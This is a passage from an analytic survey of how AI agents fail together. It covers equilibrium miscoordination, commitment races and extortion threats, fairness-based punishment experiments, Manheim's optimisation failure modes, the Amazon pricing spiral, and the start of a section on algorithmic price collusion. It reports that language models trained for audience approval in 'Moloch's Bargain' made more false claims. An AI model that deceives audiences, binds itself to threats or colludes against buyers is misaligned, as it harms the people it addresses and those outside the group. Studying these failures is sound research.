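Suppose that player 1's agent takes turns and punishes any departure, while player 2's agent follows the 12-to-7 pattern and also punishes any departure. Each agent is playing an equilibrium strategy. The two patterns soon require different moves, so each agent treats the other's move as a departure and drives on to punish it. They can then crash in every round. Proving that an agent plays an equilibrium strategy therefore doesn't guarantee how well it will do against an agent from a different equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game,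 the same proof would guarantee a minimum payoff.

Clifton concludes that developers cannot judge whether an agent is safe by examining it in isolation. Two companies could each train agents to be fair, by a reasonable definition, and the agents could still get terrible results when they interact. He is more hopeful about principals who can talk before deployment, because they all want to avoid a crash even if they disagree about what is fair. The danger is greatest when companies or governments deploy agents without consulting each other.

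### When agents start from different beliefs

Agents can also clash because they hold different beliefs about each other's private information. Game theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming a common prior, meaning that all players start with the same probabilities for that information. Clifton sees no reason to expect a common prior among AI agents built by different principals, and calls the difficulty of arriving at one the prior selection problem.

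In his example, one agent demands resources from another and threatens serious damage if it refuses. Some agents that make threats have bound themselves to carry them out, and others are bluffing. Suppose, for illustration, that the target would lose 10 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. If the target thinks the threat is real with probability *p*, refusing has an expected loss of 100*p*, so it gives in only when *p* is above 0.1.

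An agent that can bind itself to carry out a threat will do so if it expects the target to give in. Suppose the target would lose 10 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. The threatener assumes the target sees a 0.3 probability that it will follow through. Refusing would then mean an expected loss of 30, so the threatener expects the target to give in, binds itself and makes the threat. But the target puts the probability at 0.05. Its expected loss from refusing is only 5, so it refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat. Both get the outcome they like least, although each made the best decision given its beliefs.

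A shared belief would have prevented this. If both agents used 0.3, the target would pay, and if both used 0.05, the threatener would expect a refusal and make no threat. But a shared belief does not prevent extortion, because a target that also uses 0.3 loses 10 every time.

Clifton argues that even capable agents may not correct the mistaken belief, because an agent learns little about another's private information from ordinary observation, and many different starting beliefs can be reasonable. Asking the target what it believes does not help much, because the target has an incentive to understate how seriously it takes the threat. If the target could inspect the threatener's code, it could find out whether the threat was real, but the threatener might still be wrong about whether the target had bound itself to refuse.

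### Three causes of costly conflict

In 2022, Clifton classified the ways that agents maximising their expected payoffs can end up at a joint minimum. He argues informally that three causes cover all but a few implausible cases. The taxonomy builds on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 account of why rational states go to war.

- Private information that a side has a reason not to disclose, as in the territorial dispute with the hidden army.
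- Inability to commit: the sides would accept a peaceful settlement if they could trust each other to keep it. A country may attack a rival because it expects the rival to become much stronger, for example. The rival would gladly promise to stay weak or pay compensation, but cannot make the promise believable.
- Miscoordination: the game has peaceful equilibria, but the agents choose strategies that do not fit together.

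The third item on Fearon's own list was different, namely that some prizes cannot be divided. An example in Clifton's research agenda, taken from the political scientist Robert Powell, shows why this should not be a separate obstacle. Suppose two countries both want a territory worth 1, the first would win a war with probability 0.7, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. They expect 0.6 and 0.2 from fighting. If they instead run a trusted simulation of the war and give the whole territory to the simulated winner, they expect 0.7 and 0.3. But the simulated loser has no reason to hand over the territory unless something binds it, so the problem is again one of commitment.

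Fearon's list omits miscoordination because he assumed states would coordinate on an efficient equilibrium whenever one existed. Clifton drops this assumption because maximising expected payoff does not by itself lead to any equilibrium.

As agents become more capable, they might outgrow two of the obstacles to transparency from the previous section, the time it takes them to redesign themselves and the late arrival of the ability to inspect others, because these mainly affect an early period. Incompatible commitments could remain a problem after that period, because an agent sometimes has to commit before it knows what the others will commit to.

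A partial improvement might even make conflict worse. If threats become more believable, agents may make them more often, and a few will go wrong. Clifton says some of his organisation's internal modelling supports this, but unpublished modelling is weak evidence.

Clifton also considers agents that do not mind conflict much. An agent that counts half of its rival's losses as its own gain would see a war in which each side loses 10 as a loss of only 5, so it would accept fewer settlements. He thinks it unlikely that agents would see conflict as no loss at all, but worries that training could push them in this direction. If developers select agents for doing better than their opponents, an agent can succeed by giving up some of its own payoff to reduce its opponents' payoffs by more.

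### Would agents settle on a poor equilibrium together?

Two hunters who both hunt hare do not fit any of Clifton's three causes, because they have no secrets, their predictions are right, and hunting stag together would need no enforcement. Clifton mentions the case only in an appendix, where he says it "seems unlikely" that agents would coordinate on an equilibrium but miss an efficient one. He gives no argument for this and accepts that his assumptions do not rule out such an outcome.

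How plausible Clifton's concession is depends on how the agents came to expect the same thing. Agents that formed their expectations through discussion would be unlikely to agree to hunt hare. But in the stag hunt from the opening section, a promise to hunt stag is poor evidence of what an agent will do. A hare hunter gets 3 if its partner hunts stag and 2 otherwise, so even an agent that plans to hunt hare gains by persuading its partner to hunt stag. Conditional commitments remove this problem, so the concession seems right for agents that can make them.

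It is much weaker for agents that learn what to expect from experience. Suppose agents enter a population where nearly everyone hunts hare. They learn, correctly, that their partners will hunt hare, so they do the same. A more intelligent agent would predict its partners more accurately and be more certain that switching alone is a mistake.

Large groups make coordination harder, as they did in van Damme and Carlsson's model. If a hunter thinks that each of nine others will independently turn up with probability 0.95, the chance that all nine come is only 0.95⁹, or about 63 per cent. Learning may not lead to a stable result either. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* notes that when players imitate whoever earns more, their behaviour can cycle indefinitely.

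So Clifton's confidence that agents will not settle together on a poor equilibrium is reasonable for a few agents that deliberate and can make binding commitments, but it does not extend to large populations of agents that adapt to whatever the others already do.

### Incompatible demands

Agents that aim for an efficient outcome can still miss it by asking for too much. Suppose two AI systems must divide a surplus of 100, and each can irrevocably commit to a demand. If the demands add up to more than 100, both get nothing. Each system thinks there is a 70 per cent chance the other will settle for 40 and a 30 per cent chance it will demand 60. Demanding 60 then has an expected payoff of 42, compared with 40 for demanding 40 and 35 for demanding 50. Both systems therefore commit to demanding 60 and get nothing.

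The systems in this example were wrong about each other, but they could clash even if their beliefs were accurate. If every system demanded 60 with probability 1/3 and 40 otherwise, this would be an equilibrium, because no system could gain by choosing differently. One pair in nine would still make incompatible demands.

Agents can clash even if neither is greedy. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, imagines two AI systems that each decide to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying by different standards of fairness. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division with the highest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When the systems meet many years later, they are locked into a war.

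The two solutions can differ a lot. Suppose that two systems share 100 hours of computing time, but the second can use at most 50 of them. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each system 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each system two-thirds of the most it could use, which is about 67 hours for the first and 33 for the second. If the first system insists on 67 hours and the second on 50, their demands total 117 hours. Each can defend its demand with a respectable theory, so it isn't obvious that either has made an error that greater intelligence would correct.

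### Commitment races

Kokotajlo explains why agents he calls consequentialists might not wait until they know enough to make compatible commitments. These agents choose entirely by expected consequences, so they take no account of how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to a believable threat unless it fears for its reputation. Whoever makes a visible commitment first can therefore control what the rest do, as in Chicken, where the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins.

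The symmetric version of Chicken in Clifton's research agenda shows how strong the incentive can be. Each player gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. Suppose each agent can either race to commit to driving straight or hold back.

- If both hold back, assume that both swerve and get 0.
- If only one races, the other learns of its commitment and swerves, so the racer gets 1 and the other gets −1.
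- If both race, assume a 5 per cent chance that each binds itself before it hears about the other's commitment. They then crash. Otherwise, each is equally likely to be first. Each expects 0.05 × (−10), or −0.5.

Each agent does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 1 rather than 0 if the other holds back, and −0.5 rather than −1 if the other races. Both therefore race, although both would do better if neither did. The choice is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of simultaneous commitment is below 10 per cent. Above 10 per cent, it becomes another game of Chicken, since each agent then wants to race only if the other does not.

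*The Commitment Races problem* argues that even highly intelligent agents may not foresee the disaster. They would all benefit from learning more before they committed, but each would benefit from committing earlier than the others, so they may decide while they are still ignorant. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, but Kokotajlo argues that they might be common among AI systems because software can bind itself by changing its own code and AI systems may have weaker reasons to protect their reputations. He adds that people do fight and threaten each other where no authority restrains them. He hopes that any agent foolish enough to fall for the argument for committing early would be too foolish to be dangerous, but he would not count on it.

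He presents the argument tentatively and does not claim that disastrous commitments are the default. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that agents are consequentialists in his sense. An agent that refused to reward threats, even when refusing made it worse off in the short term, would remove most of the gain from committing first. But such agents need to agree on what counts as a threat, as his bullying example shows.

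Transparency has mixed effects on these races. Clifton notes in his agenda that an agent has less reason to throw out its steering wheel if nobody can see it do so, which makes secrecy safer. But agents that watch each other closely are less likely to commit simultaneously by accident. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) tested learning agents that could see each other's parameters and anticipate how the other would learn. In Chicken, agents that anticipated a moderate amount did better than those that anticipated less or more. When two of these moderate agents met, however, they got about 20 each, halfway between the payoff for driving on while the other yields and the payoff for yielding while the other drives on. The paper concludes that transparency provided little benefit in Chicken.

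*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) argued that a superintelligent system (ASI) could resist the pressure by refusing to simulate the other agent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. He still claimed that his scheme would stop slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into a disaster. That would be valuable if it worked, but it would not stop the race.

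### Experiments with different ideas of fairness

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested whether learning agents clash when they have different standards of fairness. They note that much research on cooperation uses games with only one obvious way to cooperate. In the simplest game they use instead, two people want to attend a concert together but have different tastes.

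| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both concerts are efficient equilibria, and each can be reasonably defended. Bach gives the highest total payoff (5 rather than 4), while Stravinsky is better for whoever is worse off (2 rather than 1). Tossing a coin gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which yields the highest product of average payoffs, 4.5. The difficulty comes from the asymmetry between the players' payoffs. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, every impartial standard would recommend the coin toss.

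The experiments compared self-play, in which agents meet the partners they trained with, and cross-play, in which they meet agents trained separately. One training method had no explicit standard of fairness and let each agent take account of how its partner was learning. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the agents trained this way cooperated in cross-play as well as self-play. In the repeated concert game, separate training runs settled on different concerts, although nobody had designed them to, so agents that did well with their own partners often failed with agents from other runs.

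In another method, the experimenters gave each agent a standard of fairness and trained it to punish partners that violated that standard. They used a larger game in which two agents move around a grid collecting coins, some of which they can collect only together. Collecting coins together produces the highest total payoff but benefits one agent more than the other. The agent that benefits less can make up the difference by taking other coins for itself.

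The table shows how well separately trained agents did when they met. "Total" agents aimed for the highest total payoff, "equality" agents also gave weight to equal payoffs, and "flexible" agents accepted either standard. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of these standards, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

| | Player 2: total | Player 2: equality | Player 2: flexible |
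|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Player 1: equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Player 1: flexible** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A disagreement about fairness cut the score to 0.12 when player 1 cared only about the total and player 2 wanted equality. With the standards reversed, the score was 0.92. In the first case, the disadvantaged agent probably took the extra coins it considered fair, and its partner mistook this for cheating. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents punishing partners that were only following another impartial standard. In the reverse case, the disadvantaged agent would have asked for less than its partner was willing to give. Different standards may therefore be harmless unless they lead each side to claim more than the other will allow.

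Flexible agents first checked whether a partner was following another acceptable standard, and punished the partner only if it was not. Replacing player 2's equality agent with a flexible one raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and replacing player 1's agent raised it to 0.91.

But a flexible agent that meets an inflexible one ends up following the inflexible agent's standard. Each principal therefore has a reason to deploy a stubborn agent and hope that the other deploys a flexible one, which is another game of Chicken. Stastny and colleagues show that this problem is partly unavoidable. Suppose that in the concert game, player 1's agent follows an equilibrium built around Bach and player 2's agent follows one built around Stravinsky. Player 2's agent cannot average more than 1, because otherwise player 2 would have gained by departing from the Bach equilibrium. By the same reasoning, player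 1's agent cannot average more than 2. An agent that reliably did better against partners with other standards would have to be open to exploitation.

The agents were small neural networks playing simple games. They knew each other's payoffs exactly but couldn't discuss what was fair. The results show that the mechanism is real, but not how often it would affect more capable agents. Agents that could talk would be less likely to mistake a different standard of fairness for cheating, but they would still have to decide which of them should give way.

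### Is the problem only ignorance of one's partner?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought Clifton's talk of equilibria and priors made the problem sound more special than it is. He thought the main difficulty is that an agent's best action depends heavily on who its partner is, which it may not know. He expected a fairly good outcome if even one agent understood its partner. He also doubted that coordination between principals was a natural solution, since principals who could coordinate fully on their agents' design might as well deploy a single agent.

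Clifton answered that the formal version shows why the problem would remain even if every agent reasoned perfectly. Which strategy is best depends on what the other players do, so something has to select among the equilibria. He agreed that principals could make sure their agents understood each other, and thought this was a reason to have them coordinate before deployment.

The researcher Michael Dennis defended studying many agents. There may be good reasons to have more than one, such as avoiding a single point of failure or a concentration of power. Principals may also be able to communicate enough to agree on some things, but far too little to cover every situation their agents could face. Agents can know a lot about each other and still fail to coordinate.

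In the same discussion, Shah suggested that two agents cannot both have complete beliefs about each other, because an agent's beliefs about its partner would include the partner's beliefs about the agent, and so on without end. Dennis replied that game theorists avoid this regress by giving all players beliefs over one shared set of possible worlds. Clifton agreed, but pointed out that someone still has to choose the shared prior, which is the prior selection problem again.

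Shah is probably right that many clashes result from not knowing one's partner. The agents in the grid game would have avoided their worst results by recognising each other's standards and adapting. But knowledge does not benefit both sides equally. A driver who knows that the other has thrown out the steering wheel will swerve to avoid a crash, and the driver who threw it out gets the better payoff. A principal may therefore prefer to deploy an agent that others know will not yield. If both principals do this, their agents will clash even if they understand each other, because neither can change course.

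## The view that optimising imperfect measures makes agents fail together

Agents can fail together even when they share a goal and none threatens another. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that every agent works from a simplified picture of the world and of the other agents. Several agents optimising at once can push the world into a state where those pictures no longer hold, although none of them could have done so alone.

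Manheim defines a multi-agent optimisation failure as a case in which the actions of one or more other agents lead an agent that could have done well to harm its own results. Either the agent's measure no longer tracks its goal, or its actions no longer have the effects it learned to expect. The other agents may be malicious or just carrying out their own tasks. He names five modes of failure.

- Accidental steering: several agents together change a system in a way that at least one of them did not anticipate.
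- Coordination failure: agents clash although their goals are compatible.
- Adversarial optimisation: an opponent exploits gaps in the victim's model, as when traders start a price movement to lure automated rivals into buying.
- Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent plants false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hides true evidence.
- Goal co-option: an opponent who controls the computer on which the victim runs alters the victim's reward, data or output.

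An attacker usually gains from an attack, so the adversarial modes tend to produce a winner and a loser. Accidental steering and coordination failure can leave every agent worse off, so either could lead to a joint minimum.

### Why every model leaves something out

Manheim uses poker as his motivating example. By his count, two-player Texas hold 'em has about 2.8 trillion possible situations before anyone bets, and a third player raises the number to 3.3 quadrillion. Betting adds a harder problem, because a player has to infer from each bet what the opponent holds, allow for bluffing, and consider what the opponent will infer from the player's own bets. Programs handle this by simplifying the game, and many learning systems simplify further by treating other agents as random noise.

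Manheim thinks some simplification is unavoidable, because even Go has more possible continuations than there are atoms in the universe. An agent's control of a system will be imperfect if the system is more complex than the agent's model of it. Optimisation makes this worse because it moves the system away from the conditions in which the agent learned that model. His follow-up post, *Multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models*, adds that game theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that players reason perfectly from evidence and know each other's goals, but real agents are too small to meet either assumption fully.

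### Accidental steering

One of Manheim's models shows how agents with a shared goal can wreck it. Each agent controls its own quantity *x* and uses *x* as its measure of success. The value of the shared goal depends on the total, Σ*x*:

- *a* + Σ*x*, as long as Σ*x* is no higher than a threshold *T*;
- *a* − Σ*x*, once Σ*x* exceeds *T*.

With five agents, *a* = 10 and *T* = 20, the total is 20 and the goal is worth 30 if each agent sets *x* to 4. If each raises *x* to 5, every agent's own measure improves by a quarter, but the total rises to 25 and the goal is worth 10 − 25, or −15.

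Now suppose no agent can raise *x* above 5. The table shows what happens as more agents set *x* to 5 while the rest keep it at 0.

| Agents at *x* = 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the shared goal | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | −15 |

A developer who tested one agent, or any group of up to four, would see only improvement.

This failure differs from a stag hunt in which everyone hunts hare. Two hunters can understand their game perfectly and still both keep hunting hare, whereas here the entire loss comes from what the agents measure and what they cannot see. If the five agents optimised the goal itself, knew the threshold and could see the total, any agent with room to spare would raise its *x* when the total was below 20, and any agent would do better by lowering its *x* when it was above 20. They would stop at exactly 20, which is the joint maximum.

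Manheim suggests that overfishing across several regions has a similar structure. Each fleet sees its local stock, but the fish population collapses at a threshold that depends on the catch everywhere, and then recovers very slowly. Fleets are usually also selfish, which makes matters worse. He expects uncoordinated agents to be especially prone to accidental steering because each tends to look for a factor that no other agent is exploiting yet. Such factors are easier to change and more rewarding, but no agent tracks the combined effect of the changes.

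### Two pricing programs and a biology book

Manheim's example of a runaway interaction between real programs is the Amazon price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed new copies listed for more than $1 million. Used copies cost about $35, according to Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon*.

Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, let programs set their prices. According to Eisen's reconstruction, quoted in The Register (2011), profnath's program set its price once a day at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. The two factors multiply to about 1.268, so each daily round raised both prices by roughly 27 per cent. At that rate, a $106 book passes $23 million in 52 rounds.

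The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Profnath then cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found that the price had risen to $237.19 by 23 April, so the spiral had evidently begun again.

Each rule makes sense if the competitor's price is fixed. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) reports Eisen's guess that bordeebook did not own the book, and so would have needed a margin to buy a copy elsewhere and resell it. But when both sellers keep repricing, prices rise without limit if the product of their two factors is above 1, and neither seller controlled that product. If profnath had undercut by 25 per cent instead, the product would have been about 0.95 and both prices would have fallen towards zero.

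The programs followed fixed rules, and a price ceiling in either one would have stopped the spiral. The case therefore supports Manheim's modest claim that runaway dynamics can arise in the simplest systems. It is poor evidence about capable agents, which could presumably work out that nobody would pay a million dollars for a book available second-hand for $35.

### Contention between agents with the same goal

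Manheim's category of coordination failure is broader than miscoordination, and includes stable outcomes in which agents waste resources competing with each other. In his contention model, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource. Each agent gets a share proportional to its bid, then pays to use the resource with the money it has left after bidding.

Suppose two agents with the same goal are bidding for a resource, and each has 10 units of money. If both bid 1, each gets half the resource and has 9 units left to spend on using it. If both bid 5, each still gets half but has only 5 units left, so together they have spent 8 more units for the same result.

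Agents with the same goal may bid against each other because they don't know that they share it, or because their developers gave each a proxy that covers only its own work. Suppose two agents each have 10 units of money and can bid 1 or 3 for a resource. Each agent's output is its share of the resource times the money it has left, and both principals care about total output. If both agents bid 1, each produces 4.5. An agent that bids 3 against 1 gets three-quarters of the resource and keeps 7 units, so it produces 5.25, while the other produces 2.25. If both bid 3, each produces 3.5. Agents that maximise their own output are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. They both bid 3, and total output falls from 9 to 7.

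Research in every field may benefit everyone, but researchers who compete for a fixed pool of grants put effort into applications that they could have put into research. Manheim thinks this waste is sometimes large enough to cause a net loss. A weaker agent can also do harm by winning resources that it then uses badly. Language-model agents can waste effort on competition as well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents sent 2.4 million requests to a shared job queue, which accepted 117.

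Contention looks easier to prevent than accidental steering, since the agents would only need to agree to bid low. Manheim adds two conditions, drawing on the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources. Somebody has to anticipate or notice the conflict, and the agents need a reliable mechanism for resolving it. But agents may learn to exploit that mechanism.

### When over-optimisation is useless and when it is harmful

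Optimising an imperfect measure does not always do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart effect, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. The paper defines the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the discrepancy, and examines what happens to *G* when someone keeps only the options with the highest *M*. If the discrepancy is independent of the goal, the effect on *G* depends mainly on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values.

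Suppose an option needs a measure of at least 10 to be selected. A good option with a goal value of 1 needs a discrepancy of at least 9, and a bad one with a goal value of 0 needs at least 10. The result depends on how far each option's discrepancy is likely to exceed its minimum.

- If discrepancies follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected overshoot shrinks as the minimum rises. The good option, which needed less luck, overshoots slightly more. Higher scores still point towards better options, though less and less strongly.
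- If they follow an exponential distribution, the expected overshoot is the same for both options. Among the selected options, a higher score no longer carries any information about the goal, so further optimisation is useless.
- If they follow a power law, under which extreme values are much more common, the expected overshoot grows in proportion to the minimum. Suppose it is half the minimum. The bad option then has an expected score of 15 and the good option one of 14.5, so selecting harder favours the worse option.

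A measure may have to track the goal very closely to be safe to optimise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when the discrepancy between the two is heavy-tailed and the goal has a limited range, a correlation of 0.99 is not enough to justify selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent of options. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. But if extreme values are sufficiently more common in the goal than in the discrepancy, most of the highest-scoring options really are excellent.

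The harm also has a limit in the power-law case above. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal rises, then falls back to what a random choice would give. The limit disappears if the discrepancy depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the heaviest tails and the expected value of the goal falls without bound. The measure also becomes harmful in Manheim's threshold model, because beyond *T* every increase in the agents' measures lowers the goal.

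These theorems concern a single optimiser, but they bear on groups because El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its surroundings can create heavy-tailed discrepancies. They simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever the user has already seen. To choose among 100,000 candidate algorithms, they used a measure that was right about the user's underlying taste but underestimated the drift. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the real goal across the candidates. The best candidate scored 56,539 on the real goal, while the candidate that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the real goal.

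El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this suggestive rather than compelling, which seems right for a toy simulation with one user. The Amazon spiral shows how other agents can create similar feedback. Each seller based its next price on the other's, so the gap between the asking price and what a buyer would pay multiplied every day. A test against a fixed list of competitors' prices would not have revealed the problem.

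### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when developers train language models to win over an audience. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which Moloch stands for competition that leaves every competitor worse off.

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches from descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to remain truthful. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, each played by GPT-4o-mini with its own biography, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. A second training method, which they call text feedback, also taught the model to predict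 the audience's comments.

They compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new items per task, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for falsehoods and other harmful content. The table gives results for text feedback. The gain in win rate is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 per cent.

| Model and task | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
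|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Populist rhetoric in the election task and posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour also became more common. Nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm got worse. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more often after training and spread less disinformation.

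The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. El and Zou's headline figure, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation, is for Qwen on social media, where false posts rose from about 17 to about 49 out of 1,024. That is a substantial change, but the 14 per cent rise in misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches amounts to about three or four extra pitches, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

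El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by facts such as age, education and income instead of biographies. The trained models again won more often. On average, populism rose by 19 per cent and misrepresentation by 18 per cent, but disinformation in the election task did not change. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The effect therefore depends on the audience, and some of it may be specific to the simulation.

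They also asked real people to choose between product descriptions written by the trained and untrained versions of Llama. People chose the trained version's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), close to the simulated result. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more persuasive, though it doesn't show that falsehoods were the reason. El and Zou point out that real buyers can also check claims and punish sellers who lie. The simulated audience couldn't, because it saw only the messages.

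The experiment supports only part of Manheim's view. It shows that fairly light optimisation for a proxy, the audience's approval, can make messages less honest. It does not show several agents failing together, because each model trained on choices between its own messages and never faced a rival that was also learning. El and Zou's warning of a race to the bottom is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. A seller wins about 56 per cent of customers if it trains its model and its competitor does not. If both train equivalent models, each presumably goes back to 50 per cent and the customers read more false claims. The sellers would also be worse off if lying harmed them, for example through fines or lost trust, but otherwise only their customers would be.

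### Are these old problems with new names?

Economists have long studied shared resources and conflicts of interest, so one might doubt that Manheim has found anything new. A reader of his follow-up post thought that his coordination failures resembled a large prisoner's dilemma, and classed the adversarial modes as principal-agent problems, in which someone delegates a task to an agent with different interests and cannot fully observe what it does. The reader added that overfishing would still happen if everyone knew exactly what it would lead to. Rauba and Cepenas (2026) argue more generally that researchers should treat multi-agent AI systems as principal-agent problems. They say that economists had already defined behaviour that AI researchers now call "covert subversion", and had proposed remedies.

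Manheim agreed that economics, law, political science and other fields contain a great deal of relevant work, but he doubted that mapping all the connections would help AI researchers enough to justify the effort. He also said that game theorists had told him their solutions were fragile, since very minor changes to a problem can upset them.

The objection is largely right about contention. The usual remedies for a prisoner's dilemma apply to the bidding game. Because the principals want the same thing, they can also use a simpler remedy and reward both agents for total output.

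It is less convincing for accidental steering, which even the reader found new. In an ordinary commons problem, a fisher who knows that the stock is about to collapse may still gain from one more boatload, because most of the loss falls on others. In the threshold model, no agent gains anything it values by pushing the total past 20, so all five would welcome a limit of 4 each and keep to it without enforcement. The principal-agent framework doesn't fit accidental steering well either, because the agents have no conflicting interests to conceal. That framework suits Moloch's Bargain better, at least for a seller who wants honest pitches and cannot check every one.

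An old problem can still be serious. If the failures are familiar, developers have more remedies to choose from, but they still have to identify which problem they face.

### Would better models of other agents remove the failures?

The loss in the threshold model comes from ignorance, but Manheim doubts that more capable agents would avoid it. An agent that models the others must also model their models of it, so making every agent more sophisticated gives each of them more to understand. He expects sophisticated agents to trigger more of these failures, and takes the mildness of those seen by 2018 as a sign of how rudimentary the agents were. In the follow-up post, he argues that good intentions would not be enough either, because agents that have agreed to cooperate can still fall into accidental steering and coordination failure.

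Greater power can create the danger. If each of the five agents could raise *x* only to 3, the total would never exceed 15 and the goal would be worth 25. An upgrade that lets each agent reach 5 takes the group over the threshold.

But Manheim's conclusion that such failures are unavoidable does not follow from the fact that all models simplify. An incomplete model must be wrong about something, but not necessarily about anything that matters. As he notes, programs with simplified models already play two-player poker at a superhuman level. The five agents could avoid the threshold without understanding each other's reasoning if they could all see a running total and knew roughly where the threshold lies.

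Agents could also optimise less. A quantilizer, one of the proposals Manheim discusses, picks at random from the best fraction of its options instead of always taking the top one. If all five agents take the maximum, the total always exceeds 20. If each instead picks *x* at random from the upper half of its range, between 2.5 and 5, the total exceeds 20 in 22.5 per cent of cases. A group that faces the choice repeatedly will still probably collapse before long. Manheim likewise thinks that limits on individual optimisation can prevent some accidents but do not protect against failures of the whole system.

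He adds that human oversight is too slow for many automated systems, and that formal safety rules work best where people understand the situation almost completely, as with the physics of keeping cars apart. He expects that combining methods will reduce the failures but not eliminate them, and that competition will favour fast systems over safe ones.

A shared running total works only if somebody knows which quantity to add up. This is obvious in the five-agent example, because the model has only one quantity to total. In a fishery or a market there may be thousands of candidates, and Manheim observes that people often discover such a limit only when something breaks. Better models would help agents that can recover from the first collapse and learn from it, but would help much less if that collapse did lasting damage, or if each agent saw only its own measure and could not tell that it had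 contributed.

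## The view that successful coordination between AI agents is the danger

The failures described so far leave the agents worse off than they could have been. Some researchers worry more about agents that succeed, because a group can maximize its joint payoff at the expense of everyone outside it. Two sellers who avoid a price war have solved a coordination problem, just as the optimistic view predicts, but their customers pay higher prices. Hammond and colleagues list collusion, along with miscoordination and conflict, as one of three ways in which multi-agent systems fail. Collusion here means any cooperation that benefits the agents at others' expense, whether or not they agreed to it.

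### How two sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests pricing agents in a simulated market. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. In every round, each firm sets a price, and buyers choose one of the products or buy nothing. A product with price *p* has an appeal of e^((2 − *p*)/0.25), and buying nothing has an appeal of 1. Each firm's sales are 100 units times its product's share of the total appeal. A firm that cuts its price therefore takes some, but not all, of its rival's customers.

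When both firms charge about $1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone. This is the competitive price, the equilibrium of a single round. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about $1.92. The table shows what each side gets per round. The buyers' surplus is the most they would have paid for their purchases, minus what they paid.

| | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
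|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.3 | $22.3 | $71.5 | $116.1 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $33.7 | $33.7 | $32.7 | $100.2 |
| Firm 1 charges $1.66, firm 2 charges $1.92 | $41.2 | $20.1 | $45.7 | $107.0 |

Raising the price from $1.47 to $1.92 earns the two firms about $23 more in total and costs the buyers about $39. Most of that loss is the extra 45 cents on each of the 73 units they still buy, and the rest comes from the 21 units they no longer buy. The $1.92 price maximizes the firms' joint profit, and both firms prefer it to the competitive price. If the buyers' losses are counted too, the competitive outcome is much better.

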